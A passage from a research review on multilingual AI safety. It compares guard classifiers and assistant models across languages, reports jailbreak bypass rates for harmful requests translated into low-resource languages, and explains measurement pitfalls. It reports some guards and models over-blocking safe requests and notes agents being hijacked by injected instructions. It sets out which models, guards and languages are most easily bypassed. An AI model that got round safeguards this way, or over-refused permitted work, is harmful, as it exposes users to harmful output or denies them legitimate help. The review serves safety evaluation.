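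WildGuard scored near zero in Tamil for a similar reason. Its developers' data set is only in English, according to *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Yet WildGuard scored 68.8 in Chinese, presumably because its underlying language model had already been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

The table mainly measures how often classifiers miss forbidden texts. Since 77% of the texts are forbidden, a classifier that flagged all of them would have an F1 of about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 systems. A classifier can therefore score high here despite many false alarms. The setup also helped the two leaders. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's intermediate label, "controversial", as a flag, and they gave gpt-oss-safeguard RabakBench's own policy to apply. Most of the others applied their own policies, whose categories the researchers matched to RabakBench's as closely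 as they could.

Of the 1,341 texts, 293 came from an automated search for hard cases, which looked for Singlish texts that any of five classifiers got wrong. The five included Llama Guard 3 and the AWS, Azure and OpenAI services. The search probably lowered these four systems' Singlish scores, so the gaps between their scores on Singlish and on the other languages may look smaller than they should.

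Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The published confidence intervals extend less than 0.2 points either side of each score, which is far too narrow for 1,341 texts. Azure's Chinese score was 73.6 in the main test but 67.0 in the separate run.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which introduces a test set for seven Southeast Asian languages, instead criticizes RabakBench for using texts that began as comments on online forums, because these resemble people talking to each other more than to a chatbot. The RabakBench team rephrased some comments as requests, but the criticism seems fair for the rest.

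Scores like these also go out of date. Llama Guard 4 scored 27 points higher than Llama Guard 3 in Tamil but only one point higher in Chinese, so a new version can improve much more in one language than in another. Perspective is closing, so its scores will soon be only of historical interest.

### What makers of multilingual guard models report

PolyGuard is a family of guard models for 17 languages: English, ten other European languages, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 1.91 million examples, about three quarters of them machine translations from English and the rest real conversations with chatbots. On their own test set of 29,000 examples, the best version of PolyGuard scored 87.1 on harmful requests, and the best of the other models, Llama Guard 3, scored 68.0.

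That comparison favours PolyGuard, because the test set and most of its training data are translations of the same English collection. On test sets from other sources, its average lead over the next-best model was only about four points (74.9 against 70.5). The gap between its English and non-English scores varied widely. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, it scored 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages, but on XSafety it scored 72.1 in English and 35.3 in the others.

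Independent results are weaker still. On RabakBench, PolyGuard's half-billion-parameter version scored 75.7 in Chinese, one of the 17 languages it covers. Its overall average implies that it scored only about 44 on average across Singlish, Malay and Tamil. Its training included standard English but none of those three.

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the best average on RabakBench. It did much worse on UbuntuGuard, a test in ten African languages, where its F1 was 63.7 when everything was in English and 30.3 when the conversations were in African languages. The word "multilingual" on a product page may therefore be a poor guide to how well a classifier works in any particular language.

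### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that being young protects them from the health risks.

For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in that country and subject area. Two other language models then wrote a conversation in which the assistant follows the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. The team used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages, and discarded pairs with a low translation score. That left 2,307 test conversations, and for each one a guard has to decide whether the assistant broke the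 rules.

The researchers ran each model with the conversation and rules in English, with only the conversation in an African language, and with both in that language. The table gives F1 scores for the eight guard models and two of the seven general-purpose models.

| Model | All English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
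| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard has no gap here, but only because its English score is also low. The test set has equal numbers of compliant and violating conversations, so a classifier that flags everything would score about 67. The first five guards in the table learned fixed categories of harm, while this test uses rules written for each case. Their low English scores probably come more from that mismatch than from any problem with language.

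Models that take the policy as input do better, but their scores also depend on the policy's language. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 14 points when the conversation was in another language and another 30 when the policy was too. A service using it for Hausa or Zulu speakers would do better to keep its policy in English. DynaGuard, however, gained eight points when the policy was in the same language as the conversation, so the better choice depends on the model.

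Poor translation may explain part of the loss shown in the last column of the table. Before the team discarded the worst translations, conversations translated into Igbo had an average quality score of 92 out of 100, but the translated rules scored only 43. Native speakers checked 20 examples in each of four languages, and the team used their judgments to set one quality cut-off for all ten languages.

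*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used text that people had checked more thoroughly. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and annotators reviewed and corrected the machine translations into ten African languages. Each language has about 2,000 prompts, half of them safe. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or less on F1 averaged across the safe and unsafe classes, where random guessing would score about 50.

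The Llama Guard models and WildGuard erred mostly by missing unsafe prompts, while the other guards erred mostly by flagging safe ones. Both African studies found that general-purpose language models often beat specialised guard models at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Azime and colleagues found low rates of both errors in the closed commercial models, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

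### When only the user's language changes

In all of these tests, the text that the classifier judges changes language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) left that text alone and changed only the language of the user's request. They studied guards for AI agents, which are assistant models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a booking system. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the proposed action, then allows or blocks that action. An agent may propose a harmful action because a web page or email it read contained an attacker's instructions.

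The researchers took 1,220 already labeled agent steps (868 safe, 352 unsafe) from 58 user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and kept every other character the same, so the proposed action and its label are identical in every version. If a guard changes its verdict, it can't be because the harmful material became harder to read or because translation changed what was harmful.

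Some guards change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so the study also measured how often each one did so after a meaningless change in spacing. It then subtracted that rate:

adjusted flip rate = share of verdicts changed by translation − share changed by spacing

For example, TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the requests were in Turkish and 4.5% when only the spacing differed, so its adjusted rate was the difference, 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the unadjusted percentages for the four released guards built specifically for agents.

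| Guard | Spacing only | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Safiron 8B | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Of the 19 guards in the study, these four were the most sensitive to language. Averaged over the five languages, their adjusted rates ranged from 2.9 points for Safiron to 7.7 for ShieldAgent. Rewording the requests in English had a smaller effect, from 1.3 to 3.5 points, so most of the change comes from the language.

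A changed verdict is not always a worse one. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of the safe steps in English and between 4 and 8 points fewer in the other languages, with no clear loss of recall. TS-Guard blocked more safe steps in German, Turkish and Amharic but fewer in Swahili. Safiron caught only 41% of unsafe steps in English and about three points fewer in Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. AgentDoG flagged every unsafe step in every language, but it also flagged two thirds of the safe ones. (All except TS-Guard judge the whole record up to the proposed action, while the labels apply to single steps, so their error rates are rough.)

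Among the general-purpose models used as guards, the kind of error seemed to depend on size. No model with 12 billion parameters or more caught significantly fewer attacks after translation, but several blocked more safe steps, by up to five points. Only models below 10 billion parameters clearly caught fewer attacks. The largest drop was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of attacks in English and 7.4 points fewer in Amharic.

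The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed no verdicts under translation. It also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so it apparently based them on the rest of the record. This makes it robust to the user's language, but the test can't show how well a strong guard uses the request when the request matters. For instance, an order to delete a folder is fine only if the user asked for it.

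Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. When a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps, up from 12%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that for some guards, including TS-Guard, the extra changes were most common where the agent's notes repeated the request in English. They suggest that these guards react to the mismatch between the two languages. Other guards changed more often where nothing repeated the request, as if the foreign text itself were a sign of risk.

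The 1,220 steps come from only 58 requests, so a few unusual requests can move the results, and the published intervals are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those requests using two language models and translation back into English. The finding that small and specialised guards are sensitive to language seems solid, but the exact ranking of languages is less certain.

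### What predicts a small gap

The best-supported way to improve these classifiers is to train them on local text. LionGuard 2, which Tan and colleagues built for the Singapore government, is a classifier of 0.85 million parameters that runs on top of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Trained only on Singaporean forum comments, it had an average F1 of 80.3. The same design averaged 45.3 when trained only on public English data sets, and combining the two sources raised the average only to 81.5. The same team built the test, RabakBench, using the same policy and labelling method, so some of this advantage may come from the training data's similarity to the test.

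How well the underlying embedding model represents a language matters just as much. LionGuard 2 was trained on almost no text entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, yet it scored 87.8, 78.4 and 66.6 in those languages on RabakBench. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's embedding model with one from Cohere and retrained the classifier on the same data, its Tamil score fell to 3.8. A classifier can apparently learn a local policy from mixed-language English and apply it in Tamil, but only if the embedding model represents Tamil well.

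This would help explain why languages with less text sometimes score higher. On RabakBench, Llama Guard 4 scored higher in Tamil than in any of the other three languages, and nearly 20 points higher than in Chinese. Google's service scored 11 points higher in Tamil than in Singlish, and Qwen3Guard four points higher. The Singlish set is a hard baseline, however, because it is full of slang and includes the texts found by searching for classifier errors. A comparison with standard English would be more convincing, even if the gap were smaller.

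A model can also score higher in other languages than in English because its English score is poor. In AfriGuard, the only open models to do better in African languages than in English were versions of Qwen adapted to African languages. One of them, with 4 billion parameters, scored just 41.8 on the English prompts. The 9-billion-parameter version is a better example of successful adaptation, with an average of 90.6 in the African languages.

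Model size is a less reliable guide. Larger general-purpose models tended to do better on UbuntuGuard, but the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard beat the 120-billion-parameter version by 26 points when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training narrowed the larger model too much. That can't fully explain the gap, because even when neither model had the extra safety training, the larger one scored lower (64.6 against 75.4). In AfriGuard, ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version also beat the 27-billion-parameter one.

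Similarity to a well-covered language does not seem to be enough either. Swahili, Zulu, Luganda and Nyanja are all Bantu languages, but when both the rules and the conversations were in the local language, models tested on UbuntuGuard misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Luganda and Nyanja figures are imprecise because they are based on only 74 and 39 conversations. No study here compares related and unrelated languages with the same amount of training text, so the effect of kinship can't be isolated.

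Label quality affects both what a classifier learns and how accurate it appears in tests. When Tan and colleagues added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to LionGuard 2's training data, its scores fell. They suspect that the translations lost some of the abuse but kept the original labels, which would teach the classifier to confuse abusive and acceptable text. PolyGuard's annotators often disagreed about what was harmful even in the original English. Their agreement averaged 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of any classifier's measured error on such data reflects disagreement between people.

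## How often do assistants answer in one language what they refuse in another?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong, Menghini and Bach, found that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages with Google Translate raised GPT-4's bypass rate from under 1% to 79%. The team that built the MultiJail test set found harmful answers about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues.

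Both findings concern models that are now several generations old. Two larger studies from 2026 report rates ranging from 2.3% for the safest configuration in one to an average of 44.4% for the worst-scoring model in the other. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers counted.

### Bypass rates for 16 models in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five families on the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages. They ran most of the models at four settings, which differed mainly in temperature (how random the choice of each word is), for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

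GPT-5.2 graded each response on a scale from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal). A response that refused but still leaked useful details got a 3. Zhang and colleagues counted only 4 and 5 as safe. They left out the 0.7% of responses that were missing, incoherent or irrelevant. The rates below are averages over all ten languages, including English.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Bypass rate, lowest to highest (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
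|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |

The choice of model matters far more than the settings, which changed a model's rate by 2.5 points at most. Newer models were not always safer, since the oldest model had the lowest rate and the newest had the highest in both the Claude and Gemini families. Most of the 16 models are their makers' small, cheap versions (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, several versions of Gemini Flash), and larger models may behave differently.

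The GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern, giving unsafe answers most often in Swahili or Javanese. Grok did the opposite. Its 16 configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. By these numbers, Grok is poorly protected in English rather than especially well protected in Bengali.

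The count of 22 configurations that were least safe in English includes each setting of a model separately. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety and again found 22 such configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok configurations had left it. Some models are less safe in English than in other languages, but which ones seems to depend on the test set. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

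A model might look safer in Bengali because it did not understand the request. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini sort Grok's responses into genuine answers and failures to understand. Failures to understand made up 2.2% of responses, and correcting for them changed the bypass rate by less than one point. The rate in English was still six to nine points higher than in every low-resource language. This is fairly convincing evidence that misunderstanding does not explain the gap for Grok, although GPT-4.1 mini is a small model and may have missed fluent but irrelevant responses. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from the reversed configurations and found detailed compliance in English where the low-resource responses were short refusals.

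### A formula for separating the causes

A bypass rate mixes several things together: how robust the model is, how hard the requests are, how difficult the language is and whether particular requests go wrong in particular languages. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the pupils are model configurations and the questions are harmful requests. The probability of a safe response is

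P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Belongs to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model | Its general robustness |
| δ | The model in one language | How much more or less robust this model is there than in English |
| β | The prompt | How hard it is to handle safely in English |
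| γ | The language | How much harder it makes prompts in general |
| τ | The prompt in one language | Any extra difficulty that this prompt has only in this language |
| α | The prompt | How sharply it separates robust models from weak ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, using invented values, that a model has θ = 1.5 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 2. The model then responds safely in English with probability σ(2 × 1.0), or 88%. If the prompt is translated into a language with γ = 0.3, the probability falls to 80%. If this model is also weaker than usual in that language, with δ = −0.2, it falls to 73%. If the prompt has also become harder in translation, with τ = 0.5, it falls to 50%. A plain bypass rate would show only the total drop from 88% to 50%.

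The responses alone can't show whether a language is hard in general or many of its prompts are hard individually, because adding 0.1 to γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ in the same language leaves all the predictions unchanged. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other values of τ towards zero unless the data strongly favour a larger one.

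The anchors are imperfect. The team tested its selection method on simulated data in which it knew which prompts had language-specific problems. When half of the prompts had such problems, in a realistic mix of directions, so did 27% of the chosen anchors. When all the problems made prompts harder, the share rose to 60%, worse than picking at random. Flawed anchors affect the estimates of τ but not the bypass rates.

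With that caution, the estimates show where translation causes trouble beyond a language's general difficulty. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than the general shift would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about physical matters such as theft and weapons tended to have higher τ values than prompts about discrimination. Models also behaved less consistently in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on another.

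Translation quality explained little of the overall variation in τ, but bad translations did matter for individual prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages and found problems in 106. The worst translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six prompts with extreme values had severe translation errors. In one, hot-wiring a car had become warming it up, so a model that helped was answering a harmless request.

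Some perfectly translated prompts also had extreme values of τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 such prompts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Because there were so few prompts, Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

The formula predicted randomly withheld data with an AUC of 0.94. On a language absent from the data used to fit it, its AUC was 0.88, while simple averages by language did no better than chance. For a new family of models, however, a much simpler method predicted better. Looking up how often other models had handled the same prompt safely in the same language gave an AUC of 0.86, against 0.83 for the formula. A safety team that wants to know how a new model will behave in Javanese therefore gains little from the formula and would do better to test the model.

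### Counting only the requests that were safe in English

A conditional bypass rate can differ from a plain one. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 forbidden requests in English and in another language, L, with these invented results:

| | Unsafe in L | Safe in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

The conditional rate is 270 out of 900, or 30%. The plain rate in L is 330 out of 1,000, or 33%. A third researcher might report that the unsafe rate rose by 23 points, from 10% to 33%. This is lower than the conditional rate because the 40 requests that became safe in translation offset some of the 270 that became unsafe. All three figures are correct. The plain rate is the one needed to estimate what users of L will see, while the conditional rate is better for judging what translation adds to an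 attack.

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) measured the conditional rate for ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Averaged over languages, the rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. The high rates were concentrated in some language families, mostly the same ones across models.

Migone has ties to Welo Data, a division of the translation company Welocalize. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, so a large gap is good for its business. In a press release, Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone would present research on this question at a technology conference in Qatar. Welo Data's earlier *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of models and languages. The company's staff took harmful, controversial and safe prompts from existing collections,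 including MultiJail, and translated them with commercial systems, with people checking samples. An automated grader then scored more than 210,000 responses. The company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure.

Welo Data also reports that the rate of unsafe responses rose by up to 25 percentage points in low-resource languages. As the invented table shows, similar data could produce both this figure and Migone's 44.4%, which looks much larger. In the company's analysis, the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference.

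Migone is more cautious about this pattern in a later paper. The languages with the highest bypass rates also tended to have garbled translations, so the ordering shared across models may partly reflect the translation software. The models also differed in which languages had the highest bypass rates, and those differences remained under every control. This result is more trustworthy because all the models received the same translations.

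The paper also casts doubt on any ranking of models based on its data. Migone tried three conditioning schemes, or ways of estimating the same conditional rate, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme, although their responses stayed the same. In a hypothetical comparison of two models, one scheme might count every request that a model itself handled safely in English, while another might count only those that both models handled safely.

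| | Safe in English | Of these, unsafe in L | Of the 480 that both handled safely, unsafe in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 270 (30%) | 72 (15%) |
| Model B | 500 | 125 (25%) | 115 (24%) |

Model B does worse than Model A on the same 480 requests. It looks safer under the first scheme because it refused only the more obvious requests in English, and those are also easier to refuse in L.

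Chance also inflates conditional rates. If a model answers any request unsafely 10% of the time, whatever the language, then about 10% of the requests it handled safely in English will get an unsafe answer when translated, even though translation made no difference. Repeating the English requests would reveal this, much as the changes in spacing did in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test of agent guards. Correcting for chance matters most for models whose answers to the same request vary most.

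### Models, prompts and the number of tries

Results can depend heavily on which models are tested. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares eight open models on translated requests, and in Albanian their bypass rates ranged from close to zero to about a quarter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a rate near zero, but it also refused a large share of harmless requests in every language, so a low bypass rate is not always a good sign.

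The choice of requests also affects the results. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English requests and 35 to 375 translated ones (9.3%). In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), the same model gave harmful responses to 34% of English requests. Some of the difference comes from the graders, a small guard model in the first study and human annotators in the second. But the second study also used different requests, more than half of them written specially for Nigeria, and it counted even positive generalisations about ethnic groups as harmful, which many models will write even though they refuse to help with a crime.

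In Gaikwad's small test, a third of the requests produced 24 of the 35 unsafe responses. The gap between English and the other languages combined is too large to be chance, but the rate for each single language is based on only a handful of responses. Yoruba had seven, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

Gaikwad suggests that the fall from 79% in 2023 to 9.3% reflects two more years of multilingual safety training. It might, but the two figures come from different models, requests and languages, so they can't establish a trend. Repeating the 2023 test on successive models from one developer would give much better evidence.

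Another difference is the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give this calculation in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and then test the effect on Llama 2. They sent it 50 undisguised harmful requests in English, 100 times each. The model had refused every request on a single try, but over 100 tries, a Qwen3 model acting as judge classified at least one response as harmful for half of the requests.

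Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten tries, which makes the estimate steadier without raising it. If they had counted a request as a bypass whenever any of the ten tries succeeded, a true rate of 5% could have looked as high as 40%. The real increase would be smaller, because successful bypasses cluster on the same requests. Averaging suits a threat from ordinary users, who ask once or twice, while counting any success suits one from determined attackers, who can keep asking until the service bans their account.

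Nguyen and colleagues translated each request into four low-resource languages and kept the most successful result. Their rate therefore describes an attacker who tries all four languages, and it would overstate the risk to a speaker of any one of them.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single translated requests had little success against commercial models, while longer conversations in four African languages had more. Most figures in this section come from single requests, so they may understate how often assistants answer over a long conversation.

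### The same answers under three judges

Because there are thousands of responses in dozens of languages, researchers usually use a program to identify the harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such programs on 150 cases, with 50 translated requests for each of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They translated the answers back into English before running the programs on them.

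| Judge | What counts as a bypass | Bypasses out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3, following written criteria | No refusal, and an answer specific and convincing enough | 4 | 2.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks in the study under the first two judges and the least successful under the third.

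The researchers then read the 50 answers that the trained classifier had judged from Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating it as a translation task. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 answers as bypasses, so it was wrong about at least 21 of those 40. Keyword matching had counted all 50 as bypasses.

This makes the lowest figure the most believable of the three, though nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and it may miss real harm in clumsy answers. All three models are small and probably weak in the four languages. A stronger model would translate the request back less often and answer it more often, so the 2.7% rate can't be applied to current commercial assistants.

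Verdicts from better judges differ much less, but the differences still matter when bypass rates are low. Two members of Zhang's team checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts, and one agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%. When the team replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the bypass rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase of nearly half. A three-point difference between two models may therefore be due only to the judges if the studies used different ones.

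A judge can also assess only what the translation preserves. Some researchers translate the request into the target language and the answer back into English, and either step can introduce errors. A harmful answer may come back as nonsense, and a refusal may lose the usual words for refusing.

### Answers that are harmless because the model did not understand

*The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that GPT-4's answers to malicious requests in low-resource languages were more often harmful and less relevant to the request. The lower relevance partly hides the harm, because a model that produces nonsense in Yoruba, for example, will seldom say anything dangerous in it.

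Anyanwu and colleagues measured both. They wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful requests in English, had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and ran six models on all three versions. For each language, two native speakers scored a sample of 30% of the responses (about 120 per model) for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. A third person settled disagreements. The table gives percentages of all requests.

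| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 12 | 92 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 23 | 72 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 28 | 8 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 46 | 8 | 50 |
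| Aya 101 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 28 | 52 |

Qwen3 gave harmful responses to 1% of requests in Yoruba, the lowest rate of any model tested, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused only 1%. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the same requests and gave harmful responses to 28%. Its low rate in Yoruba is therefore not evidence of how it would behave if its Yoruba improved. A developer that teaches a model a new language without also teaching it to refuse in that language could easily raise the bypass rate.

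Aya 101, which its developer trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, also gave harmful responses less often in Yoruba (25% of requests) than in English (60%). But it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, compared with 68% of the English ones. If all the harmful responses were to requests it understood, the rate among those requests was nearly the same in both languages, at 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba.

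A model can give a harmful response to a request it does not understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of Yoruba requests but understood only 8%. Anyanwu and colleagues noticed that it sometimes repeated the request word for word. This may account for some of the harmful responses, since a repeated insult is still an insult.

GPT-4o mini is the clearest example of a real safety failure. In Yoruba, it understood most requests, refused almost none and gave more than twice as many harmful responses as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in all three languages and still refused more than half of the requests in each, so a model can evidently be both competent and fairly safe in Yoruba.

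GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding 50% of requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the annotators probably marked many of those refusals as not showing understanding. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests and still scored 98% on comprehension. This makes comparisons of comprehension between models unreliable, but it can't explain a drop as large as Qwen3's, from 99% in English to 8% in Yoruba. With about 120 responses per cell, differences in harm of about ten points could also be chance.

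Refusal rates can't replace a direct measure of harmful responses. Across the six models, higher refusal rates were strongly correlated with fewer harmful responses in Pidgin (−0.97), but much less so in Yoruba (−0.41). The refusal rates by resource tier that Aziz and colleagues reported should therefore not be read as a direct measure of harm either.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar mixture in models that can call a tool. Only 2.0% of responses given without a tool call were harmful, partly because models sometimes failed to understand or answer in the language. For some of the smaller models, refusals made up only 66% of responses without a tool call in Lao and 54% in Haitian Creole. The harm rate was much higher for Gemma 4 31B in Igbo, at 24.5%.

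A comparison between languages can also be distorted when a model understands a request but can't write a good answer in one of them. Gaikwad dropped a group of 25 requests about copyright after finding that Llama would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Keeping those requests would have made English look less safe than Yoruba on copyright for a reason unrelated to safety training.

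Zhang and colleagues put incomprehension at 2.2% for Grok, while native speakers found it in 92% of Qwen3's Yoruba responses. The figures are compatible because they come from different models and languages. Incomprehension probably accounts for much of the apparent safety of small open models in languages with little text, and for much less in commercial models. As models learn more languages, incomprehension will hide less of the gap in safety between languages.

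### What developers disclose

The Frontier Model Forum reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and that where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, so this is an admission by the companies best placed to know. The scarcity of such training also makes Gaikwad's explanation for the fall since 2023 less likely, at least for languages such as Yoruba. Some of the improvement could have come instead from models' better general understanding of harm, carried over from English.

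Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken. The forum adds that tests for the gravest risks (advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) are especially concentrated in English. The signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages.

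A single refusal rate in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can't show a gap between languages. Even a table of rates by language would be hard to interpret without knowing the method. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes bypass rates define success explicitly, allow the same number of responses in every comparison and check the judge. Anyanwu and colleagues would add the share of requests that the model understood. That share may matter most for a language like Yoruba, because without it a reader can't tell whether the model refused a request or failed to understand it.

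## What happens when languages, dialects and scripts are mixed?

Many assistant models are less safe when a message mixes languages than when it is entirely in English, though often not much less safe than when it is in a single low-resource language. Most multilingual safety tests use one standard language per message, which leaves out much of how bilingual people write.

### How mixed text differs from a translation

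The messages below are ordinary ones about a library.

| Form | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Singlish | Library close already, we go makan lah. | The library has closed, so let's go and eat. |
| Hindi in Latin letters, with an English word | Main library me hoon. | I'm in the library. |
| Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters and digits | El maktaba btefta7 el sa3a kam? | What time does the library open? |

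Unlike professional translations, these ways of writing have no standard spelling. In the Arabic message, 7 and 3 stand for consonants that the Latin alphabet lacks. Another writer might use an *h* instead of the 7 or leave out some of the vowels. Hindi speakers spell their word for "not" as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. A classifier's training data may include one of these spellings thousands of times and another not at all. Cleaning up the text beforehand can make things worse. A program that replaces digits with the letters they resemble, turning "l1brary" into "library", would garble the Arabic.

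Language identification can fail too. Three of the four words in the Hindi message are also English words: *main* (here "I"), *library* and *me* (here "in"). A program that must give each message a single label could easily choose English. In the Singlish message, *makan* is Malay for "eat" and the grammar isn't standard English, so neither "English" nor "Malay" describes it well. Mustafa and Wu report that the AfriHate team, which collected hate speech in 15 African languages, built its own language-identification model to handle mixed text.

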